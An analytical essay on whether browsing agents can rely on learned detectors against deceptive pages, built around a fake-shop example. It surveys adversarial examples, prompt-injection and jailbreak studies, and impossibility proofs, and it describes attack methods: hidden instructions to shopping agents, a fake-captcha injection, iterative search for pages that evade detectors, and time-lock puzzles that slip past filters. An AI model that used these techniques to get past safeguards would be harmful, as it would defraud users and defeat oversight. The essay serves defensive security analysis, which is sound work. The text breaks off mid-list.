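# Adaptive attacks and the case against relying on learned deception detection in browsing agents

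## The argument and the terms it uses

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or buys on a user's behalf. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are two commercial examples. Because the agent acts on what it reads, whoever writes a page has some influence over what it does with the user's money and accounts. Developers have responded in part by training agents to detect deceptive pages. Critics with a background in computer security argue that nobody should rely on this detection, because an attacker can keep revising a page until the agent fails to detect the deception. Some people accept the early steps of this argument but not its conclusion.

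Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to buy a specific laptop model for at most $1,200. The agent searches and follows a sponsored link to a shop that displays a well-known retailer's logo and lists the laptop at $900. The shop is fake, and its operator has no laptops and wants the $900 and the card number. If the agent mistakes the shop for the real retailer, it enters the user's saved address and card details and reports that the laptop is on its way. If it judges the page to be fake, it stops and tells the user. The operator has then lost one visit and can change the page before the next agent arrives.

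Fake shops have long been used to defraud people. AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a May 2024 report by the German group Security Research Labs that says they have taken $50 million from more than 850,000 American and European consumers since 2021, or about $59 each. The sponsored link is realistic too. The University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* describes a likely fake at the top of a Google search for a hair-care brand, and cites a count by the security firm Netcraft of 100,000 AI-generated sites that impersonate almost 200 brands.

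The laptop purchase also closely resembles a real test. For *Scamlexity*, researchers at Guardio, which sells security products, used an AI site builder to make a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused, in others it asked the user to finish the checkout by hand, and in others it filled in the saved address and card and paid without asking for confirmation. Guardio gives no tally of the runs. CyberMaterial's *Comet AI Browser Duped by Fake Shops* covered the test in August 2025, so the version of Comet tested is more than a year old.

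### What the agent sees, and where skepticism can sit

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews the papers, documentation and available code of popular agents and finds a common cycle of observing, planning and acting. To observe, the agent's software collects some mix of page text, page code and a screenshot. The text often comes from the accessibility tree, an abbreviated version of the page that browsers generate for screen readers and similar tools. The software condenses this material, adds the user's goal and some standing instructions, and sends everything to a language model. The model returns one action, such as a click or a few keystrokes. The software carries out the action in the browser, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as done.

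These views of a page can differ. On the fake laptop shop, the text contains the product name, the price and perhaps a line about secure payment. The code also contains the form fields, the link targets and any text that the styling hides from human visitors. The screenshot shows the copied logo and the layout. An agent that works only from screenshots will miss hidden text, and one that works only from code may not notice a badly drawn logo. Whichever view it uses, nearly everything the agent knows about the shop comes from material the shop's operator wrote. The web address is a partial exception, though the operator chose that too.

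Learned skepticism is any trained or prompted tendency to recognise and resist deception. Developers can add it in three places, the first of which is the agent's own model, which they can train so that it tends to stop at pages like the fake shop. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse.

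The developer can also put warnings in the agent's prompt without changing the model. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested this in *DECEPTICON* by adding definitions and examples of deceptive designs to the agent's standing instructions and telling it to avoid such designs. For the laptop purchase, the developer would add a paragraph on what fake shops look like.

The third place is a detector, a separate model that labels a page or a proposed action as hostile or harmless. Detectors can be blocking or advisory. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the blocking form in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The detector runs before or after the main model, and when it flags something, the system suppresses the output and returns a stock refusal. Cuvin and colleagues built the advisory form. A second model analyzed the screenshot and text and identified any suspicious element, and the software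 then passed its finding to the agent with an instruction to avoid that element. The agent can therefore still buy from the fake shop after an advisory detector has correctly flagged it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has almost the same list: detecting injection attempts, training a model to prioritise instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions, and marking for the model which part of its input is data.

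### Deceptive pages, prompt injections and jailbreaks

A deceptive page is a page whose author wants its reader to act on a false belief, whether or not it contains instructions aimed at an AI. The fake laptop shop is deceptive even though none of its text addresses a machine. A real shop that adds a warranty to the cart and hopes the buyer will not notice is also deceptive. Designs like the added warranty are called dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues require a dark pattern to be part of a site's own interface and exclude phishing, so by their definition the fake shop is not a dark pattern, although it is a deceptive page.

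A prompt injection is text or images in outside content that the agent takes as instructions, against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. On the laptop page, this might be a hidden line telling AI shopping assistants to send the card details somewhere else. The NCSC attributes the weakness to language models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges manipulates into using those privileges on their behalf.

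A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep confusing the term with "prompt injection". Nasr and colleagues define a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. The fake shop's operator is also an outsider working against the user. Nasr and colleagues attacked defenses against both, but the jailbreak defenses they broke are only indirect evidence about fake shops.

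The line between a deceptive page and a prompt injection is harder to draw. Suppose the fake shop shows a "session expired" notice at checkout, with a form for signing in again. The session has not expired; the operator wants the password. The notice contains an instruction of sorts, since it asks the visitor to sign in. But an agent that complies is not necessarily obeying the page. It may believe that the session has ended, which would make signing in again a sensible step towards buying the laptop. A human shopper could fall for the notice in the same way.

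The page is deceptive in either case, but whether the notice is also a prompt injection depends on why the agent complies. If the agent complies because it has a false belief about the state of the session, the page is only deceptive. If it complies because the text has the form of a command, the notice is also a prompt injection. The difference matters in practice because training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not teach it to tell whether a session has really expired. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It writes that spotting such an attack becomes as hard as spotting a lie, "and often without necessary context". The session notice fits that description well, because honest shops show the same words every day and only the server holds the information needed to tell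 whether they are true.

Guardio's researchers hid text in a fake captcha page that was plainly meant for an AI agent. The text claimed that this captcha was a special one that agents may solve for their users, and Comet clicked the button. This counts as a prompt injection under the definition above, but it is a borderline case because it relied heavily on giving the agent a false belief, rather than simply ordering it to disobey its user.

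### Static and adaptive attacks, and how to count them

A static attack is fixed and written without regard to the defense it is tested against. A researcher who collects 500 known fake shops and shows them to a new detector is running static attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to beat a particular defense, using knowledge of the defense or feedback from it. The operator of the laptop shop attacks adaptively if he installs the same agent his victims use, watches where it refuses to continue, and edits the page accordingly.

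*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an academic definition that is a little stricter. The attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, uses knowledge of that defense, and respects only the limits of the threat model. A threat model is the defender's statement of which attackers the defense should stop, described by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. If the defender then modifies the defense, an adaptive attack has to take the new version into account.

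The two kinds of attack measure different quantities. Let *x* be a deceptive page, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of all versions of it that still serve the attacker's purpose, *x* itself included. A static test gives the share of pages *x* that the detector passes as harmless. An adaptive test aims at the share of pages for which *some* version in *A*(*x*) passes, and that share can never be the smaller of the two. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, express the second quantity as an average of worst cases:

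E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the model under attack, *y* is the correct label, and *L* is a loss that can equal 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Research on images usually restricts *A*(*x*) to tiny changes in the pixels. Carlini and colleagues point out that this restriction makes less sense for malware, where the attacker may change anything as long as the program still does its damage. A fake shop is similar, since it must take a payment but the attacker can change the rest of the page.

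Researchers usually can't compute that maximum, so they approximate it by attacking as hard as they can. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker might achieve. Random testing is no substitute for these attacks because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, for which a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

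The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker meets his goal, and the choice between attempts and cases can change it greatly. Suppose the shop's operator tries 100 versions of the page and the agent buys on exactly one of them. Per attempt, the rate is 1%. If the only test case is "get this agent to buy from this shop", the rate is 100%. Even if the attacker learns nothing from his failures and each version has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, and with 300 versions it is about 95%. An adaptive attacker should do better, since each revision can build on the last.

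Published studies measure how often agents are deceived in different ways. Cuvin and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each task and counted the share of runs in which the dark pattern took effect, whether or not the agent also finished the task. OpenAI describes one malicious email that "worked 50% of the time" with one particular user request, which is a rate over repeated runs of a single case. Ersoy and colleagues report a susceptibility rate, the percentage of times an agent falls for a dark pattern, alongside task completion. Reporting both matters because an agent can avoid a trap through incompetence. An agent that gets stuck on the laptop shop's menu never reaches the checkout, so it avoids paying the fraudster without showing any skepticism.

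The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that a detector flags as hostile. If a detector sees 1,000 honest shops and flags 20, the rate is 2%. Most detectors produce a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the page. A lower threshold catches more fake shops but also blocks more honest ones. A detector that flags every shop misses no fakes, but it prevents the user from buying a laptop. Any claim about missed attacks therefore has to come with the false-positive rate.

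The standard answer in security to how much a test should let the attacker know comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer. In 1883 he published a set of rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it, as long as the key stays secret. Under this principle, designers assume that attackers know how the system works, but they don't have to publish it.

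Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to learned defenses. They let the defender keep secrets that are easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system. Random numbers that the system generates anew for each decision can qualify. The learned parameters of a fake-shop detector are hard to replace, because the detector must be retrained. Whether an attacker can extract them depends on how much a fake shop's operator learns by watching which of his pages get through. Nasr and colleagues apply the same principle to defenses for language models and assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Their stated aim is to learn whether a defense works, and they leave aside how hard it is to break.

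### The five premises

Proponents state the argument in terms of detectors, but they also mean it to cover an agent's own trained judgement and its prompted caution, because all three rely on a learned model to tell a fake shop from a real one.

1. Every learned detector makes errors on some pages.
2. Attackers can find such pages.
3. The search costs less than it earns.
4. Retraining the detector does not end this.
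5. When a user relies on a detector, the detector's error becomes the user's loss.

The first premise is that there are misses, deceptive pages that the detector would pass, at a threshold that still lets the agent shop. By itself, this doesn't establish how many such pages there are or whether anyone will ever come across one.

Premise 2 is that attackers can find them, which doesn't follow from premise 1. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but thieves still can't open most locks by guessing. Cryptography likewise relies on keys that exist but that no feasible search can find. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense may legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, but they don't count a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Guardio's version of premise 2 is that scammers have access to the same models as their victims,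 so they can tune a scam against the model until it works.

Under Premise 3, the search is a business investment. Suppose finding a page that fools the agent costs the shop's operator $20,000. At $900 a sale, he needs 23 purchases to make a profit. How many he gets depends on how many people use an agent with the same weakness and how long the page works before someone takes it down or corrects the agent. Guardio expects the number of people exposed to be very large, because a scammer who has broken one model can reuse the exploit on everyone who relies on it.

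Premise 4 addresses the defender's reply. A developer who learns of the fake shop can add it to the training data, and the retrained detector will probably catch that page. According to premise 4, other pages will still get through, and finding them will still be worthwhile for attackers. OpenAI takes a similar view in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), which says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Guardio accepts premises 2, 3 and 5 but disagrees with premise 4. It thinks today's reactive defenses will lose, and recommends training detectors to anticipate new scams before the agents go into use. Guardio sells detection and so has an interest in recommending it, but its position shows that someone could reject the argument by denying premise 4.

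Premise 5 concerns the system around the detector. It is true of the laptop purchase as described, where nothing prevents a wrong judgement from leading to payment. It would be less true if a structural control, such as a spending cap or a list of approved merchants, applied regardless of the model's judgement.

### Three conclusions that need different premises

Some proponents of this argument conclude that no learned detector can ever withstand a determined attacker. Others conclude that none has so far, or that none should be the only safeguard before a high-stakes action. These conclusions are worded so similarly that evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another.

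"No learned detector can ever hold" is the most ambitious claim. It needs premises 1 and 2 to be true, without exception, of every detector that anyone could ever train. Premises that broad already include premise 4, because a retrained detector is also a learned detector. Premise 3 matters only if "hold" means holding against attackers who weigh whether an attack is worthwhile, and premise 5 plays no part. Official statements about prompt injection stop short of this claim. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the NCSC as saying that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection, an older attack on databases, can be. That is a cautious forecast about a class of attack, whereas a claim that no detector can ever hold would need a proof or something close to one.

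The claim that "none so far has held against a determined attacker" describes past results. It requires premises 1 and 2 to hold only for detectors that people have seriously attacked. A determined attacker knows the defense and puts full effort into breaking it, so the claim does not depend on the profit in premise 3 or on any forecast about retraining. Nasr and colleagues provided relevant evidence in 2025 when they broke 12 published defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. A single detector that survived attacks of the same strength would refute the claim as worded, but the other two conclusions would still have to be argued separately.

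The conclusion that "none should be the only barrier before a costly action" is advice, and it needs only weaker versions of the first four premises. It is enough that the detector has some errors that real attackers can find faster than retraining removes them, and that finding them is worth the attackers' time and money. Premise 5 is indispensable, because without it the error does the user no harm. The advice also needs a value judgement, absent from the five premises, that the possible loss is bad enough to justify the expense and nuisance of a second barrier. Nasr and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they call detectors a useful but limited component of a broader defense, and so does OpenAI when it recommends designing agents so that a successful manipulation does little harm.

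A person can accept the advice not to rely on learned detectors and still think that somebody will one day train one that withstands adaptive attacks. Conversely, someone convinced that every detector must fail might still let an agent buy a $10 cable with a detector as the only protection, but insist on approving a $900 laptop himself.

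## Does every trained detector have exploitable errors?

Premise 1 is hardly controversial if it means only that detectors make errors, such as missing 20 of 1,000 fake shops. But the operator of the fake laptop shop gains little when a detector misses someone else's page. For his purposes, premise 1 has to mean that when the detector catches his page, some altered version would get past it and still take the payment. Researchers have studied claims of this kind most precisely for image classifiers, where they can measure how much an attacker has altered the input.

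### How small changes add up

Let *f* be a classifier, a function that gives each input *x* a label. An adversarial example is an altered input *x* + *d* for which

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

Here *d* is the change, and *e* is a limit small enough that a person would still give both inputs the same label. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Two common norms in this research are L∞, the largest change to any single pixel, and L2, the straight-line distance across all pixels.

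A toy version of the fake-shop detector shows why such examples exist. Suppose it takes as input a screenshot of 10,000 grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight and flags the page as fake if the sum is above zero. Half of the weights are +0.1 and half are −0.1. The laptop shop's sum is 4, which the logistic function converts into a 98% probability that the page is fake.

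The operator darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but there are 10,000 of them. The total therefore falls by 10, from 4 to −6, and the estimated probability drops to about 0.25%. No pixel changes by more than 1% of the range from black to white, so the shop would look the same to a person.

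*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this explanation. If an attacker can change each of *n* pixels by at most *e*, and the weights have average size *m*, the attacker can shift the total by up to *e* × *m* × *n*. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though *e* stays the same. On a screenshot of 100 pixels, the same 1% change would have moved the total by 0.1 and accomplished nothing.

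The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the operator chose at random whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, but he needs 4. A developer could therefore test this detector with random noise for years and never see it fail on the laptop shop.

Real classifiers fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and raised its error to 99% by changing each pixel by a quarter of its range. That is a much larger change than in the toy example, but people can still read the digits. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. To attack one, they computed the gradient, which shows whether brightening or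 darkening each pixel increases the network's error, and moved every pixel by *e* in that direction. This single step made one network misread 89.4% of the digits, with average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### Errors that ordinary testing misses

Groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy each published attacks of this kind on neural networks in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that made the network give that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled a series of slightly altered pictures as ostriches.

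One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit-reading networks had a test error of 1.64%. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, optimised against this network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and random noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the digits. The researchers described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds but optimisation finds easily.

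How hard it is to find such an error depends on what the attacker knows. Szegedy and colleagues had the network's parameters, so they could compute how to change each pixel. They also tried their altered digits on networks they hadn't attacked, with mixed success. For two networks of similar design, digits altered to fool the first caused a 6.6% error rate in the second, and digits altered to fool the second caused a 20.3% error rate in the first.

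### What happened to the defenses

By 2017, many researchers had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect them instead. A developer who adds a fake-shop detector to a browsing agent is in a similar position. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all ten. These were the first seven papers to propose such detectors, so they weren't chosen for being weak.

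One of the ten methods added an "adversarial" label to the ten labels of a digit classifier and trained the classifier on attacked images. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defense, the classifier flagged 98.5% of the altered digits. Carlini and Wagner then ran their search against the defended classifier, and it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended one.

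Another method used a separate detector, which caught 98% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner beat it by combining the classifier and the detector into a single function, in which an image counted as a success only if the classifier mislabelled it and the detector passed it. They attacked this function as they would an ordinary classifier, again with 100% success. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On small colour photographs, the two detectors described here could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of harmless images, even when the attackers didn't know about them.

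The next large test was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defenses disrupt the gradient, for example by adding randomness or rounding the input, so that an attacker can't follow it to an error. The errors are still there, and attackers can find them by approximating the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially.

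In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses. By then most researchers knew to attack their own defenses adaptively, and the inventors of these thirteen had tried, but their attacks were too weak. Similarly, when a developer reports that an in-house team failed to fool a new detector, the team may not have been good enough. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive examples, however, so their result isn't an estimate of how often defenses fail.

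### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training has fared better. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut their digit network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate near 90%, so the examples have to be adversarial. The adversarially trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% on the examples it misclassified.

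Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over *θ* of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *d*), *y*) ]

The inner part is the attack, a search for the change that causes the largest loss *L*. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to make that loss as small as possible. Madry and colleagues approximated the inner part with small gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, their network labelled about 87% of ordinary images correctly, and about 46% when the attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 8/255, or roughly 3% of its range. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in this defense.

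Defenses have improved slowly since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with a standard set of strong attacks, also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and records the best-known robust accuracy for each model. In a copy of the table from about 2024 that Carlini used in a query to a language model, the top model, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, labelled 93.27% of ordinary images correctly and 71.07% under attack. The attacker could therefore still cause an error on about 22% of the images, even though the task had only ten labels and each pixel could change by at most 3%. The problem is far from solved, but this model holds up much better than defenses that collapse under serious attack.

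Certified robustness is a stronger guarantee because it proves that no change of at most size *e* can alter the label of a particular input. The proof is easy for the toy detector. Changing every pixel by up to *e* can lower its total by at most 1,000 × *e*, so if *e* is below 0.004, the laptop shop's total stays above zero and the detector still flags it. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights or has more computing power.

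Proofs for neural networks take more work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made many copies of an image, added random noise to each copy, and let the classifier vote. If a share *p* of the noisy copies (more than half) gets the winning label, then no change with an L2 norm below

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If *σ* is 0.5 and 99% of the copies agree, *R* is about 1.16. In practice the classifier can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error that the developer can set in advance. RobustBench, which otherwise distrusts defenses that merely make the attacker's search harder, makes an exception for ones with "concrete provable guarantees" and gives this method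 as its example.

Certificates are a counterexample to the claim that no learned classifier can withstand attack. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot cause an error on a certified image. But Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for only 49% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5, which is the distance an attacker covers by changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

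### The jailbreak record

Browsing agents run on language models, and the longest record of determined attacks on those models is of jailbreaks. That record is only indirect evidence about fake shops, but it is worth examining because companies have invested heavily in safeguards against jailbreaks and outside experts have repeatedly tried to break them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of the institute's testing. In every system whose safeguards they tested, its testers found at least one universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

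The effort required varied by model and by type of request. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse, which companies defend against especially well. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break with a publicly known attack. The second took more than 7 hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times as much effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's discussion of these tests, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". He also reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes in other harmful categories.

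The institute found little sign that greater intelligence alone makes models more robust to attacks. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement in robustness to companies' deliberate investment in defenses, such as separate classifiers and additional training. If he is right, a company that wants its agent to resist fake shops has to build defenses against them specifically.

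A scammer wouldn't necessarily need the same number of hours. According to OpenAI, the institute's testers had access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the guardrails, and the internal reasoning of its safety monitors. They could also have some protections switched off to test the others separately. An outsider would have none of this and would probably take longer. But a universal jailbreak has to work on many requests, whereas the fake shop's operator only needs the agent to buy a laptop.

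Later tests continued the pattern for a while. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

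FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers a July 2026 test in which the research nonprofit attacked four leading models under identical conditions and found universal attacks on only two. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

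This is the best evidence so far that a learned safeguard can withstand a broad attack, but it doesn't refute premise 1. The search didn't count attacks that worked on fewer than three quarters of the requests, and FAR.AI held some techniques back. Its cost estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and it expects that an expert who learned from partial successes would find many more successful attacks. So the two models withstood an attack somewhere between static and fully adaptive. Their developers had also searched hard for attacks. OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

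OpenAI's own figures for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, are even better, but the model still makes errors. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers prompt injections in outside content, which are closer to what a browsing agent faces. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts by an automated attacker, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance could be lower or higher.

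### What the theorems prove

Past failures can't show that the next detector will fail too, but a proof could, and several researchers have attempted one. Any such proof has to exclude detectors that block everything. It also can't rest on what neural networks are able to represent, because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, networks with enough units can approximate practically any function, including ones that resist small changes. The weakness would have to come from the data, the training or the limits on computation.

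*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces adversarial examples to the geometry of the data. In a space with many dimensions, any region that fills at least half of it lies close to nearly every point outside that region. Suppose a classifier labels no more than half of all possible images "fake shop". Then nearly every possible image is either outside the "fake shop" region or can be moved out of it by a small change. The same holds for images of actual fake shops, provided they are spread widely enough among all possible images. If they are concentrated in a tiny part of the space, as natural images seem to be, the guarantee weakens and can disappear. The theorem therefore leaves open whether adversarial examples are inevitable for any particular kind of real image.

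In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Training has made the ill-behaved part very unlikely but hasn't removed it. Each sentence of a prompt is then evidence about which part is producing the text. Suppose the ill-behaved part starts with odds of one in a million, and each sentence is twice as likely to come from it as from the well-behaved part. After 20 such sentences the odds are about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ill-behaved part.

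The proof holds only if the two parts stay distinguishable and the prompt can be as long as necessary. A developer could avoid the result by limiting prompt length or by removing the bad behaviour entirely, though nobody knows how to verify that a large model's probability of that behaviour is exactly zero. The theorem also shows only that suitable sentences exist, so an attacker still has to find them.

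In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) went further and proved that attackers can easily construct bad prompts for at least some models. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before a more powerful language model does. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to create but slow to solve, and encodes the puzzle in a prompt by choosing between equally innocent wordings. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell that the prompt contains a puzzle.

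The result depends on three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Innocent prompts must be varied enough for their wording to hide a message. The filter must be significantly faster than the model, which is realistic because companies want cheap filters. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat slower filters, but in those the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's output, including filters more powerful than the model.

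The argument's weak point is the language model it relies on. Ball and colleagues prove only that there exists a model that no such filter can protect, and they do so by constructing one that solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. They admit that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but reply that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in practice. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked artificial until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. That example is a reason to keep the theorem in mind, but it doesn't show that a commercial shopping agent would decode a secret message from a laptop description.

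The result concerns filters that sit outside the model and can't see its internal workings. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model itself. That would favour training the agent's own skepticism over adding a separate detector, so the result also weakens part of the case against learned detection that it seems to support.

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since offered a proof of a broader claim, described in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). He builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any sufficiently rich mathematical theory with a finite set of basic rules is either incomplete or contradictory. He argues that guardrails are a similar system, so for any finite set of them, some prompt will get the AI to disregard them. The proof doesn't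 provide a method for finding that prompt. Vassilev doesn't conclude that guardrails are useless. He recommends updating them continually until finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have, which amounts to rejecting premise 3 rather than premise 1.

### From pixels to web pages

The operator of the fake laptop shop can redesign his page freely, so his set *A*(*x*) of usable versions is far larger than the one in the image experiments and can only contain more of the detector's errors. In the extreme case, the fake page is identical to an honest one, and no detector that sees only the page can label both correctly.

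This freedom also removes most of a certificate's value. A proof that no small change to a screenshot will fool the detector doesn't cover a screenshot of a redesigned shop. To give the same protection on the web, a developer would need a mathematical description of every version of the same scam, and a distance in pixels falls far short of that.

Searching for errors is harder on the web, however, than in the image experiments, where researchers could calculate how to adjust each pixel. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and an outsider who lacks the detector's parameters can't calculate a gradient, so he has to try a version, observe what happens and try again. Jailbreakers work under similar conditions, yet the UK institute's experts needed only minutes or hours to succeed. Nasr and colleagues also broke the 12 language model defenses they tested, so the difficulty of searching over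 text is not enough protection by itself.

A detector could exploit the limits on what an attacker can change. A fake shop has to request payment somewhere. It can't use the real retailer's web address, and a newly registered address can't quickly acquire a long history. A detector that gave these facts enough weight would leave the attacker with far fewer useful changes, however well he wrote the rest of the page. It would also flag legitimate new shops, so the developer would have to decide how many of those to block.

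## Adaptive attacks on published prompt-injection defenses

Errors help the operator of the fake laptop shop only if he can find them. According to premise 2, attackers can, and the best evidence on language models comes from three 2025 studies in which researchers adaptively attacked existing defenses. Most of these attacks were prompt injections, whereas the fake shop only lies to the agent, but the shop's operator could search for errors in the same way.

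### How the search works

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) distinguish three levels of attacker access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate gradients, like the researchers in the image experiments. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see either the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs or, at the lowest level, just the output itself. The operator of the laptop shop probably has the lowest level of access, since he can install the agent and watch whether it buys.

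At every level, the attack repeats four steps. The attacker proposes several candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how he writes new ones. For example, the shop's operator could make eight versions of his page, note how close the agent came to paying on each, and base the next eight on the best two.

Scoring is the hard step, because if all eight versions fail, the operator can't tell from the failures alone which one was closest to working. For their main automated attack, Nasr and colleagues solved this by having a second language model read the target's responses and grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

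They used four kinds of attack, which differ mainly in who or what proposes the texts:

- A gradient attack calculates which changes of wording would make the desired output more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it on only one defense.
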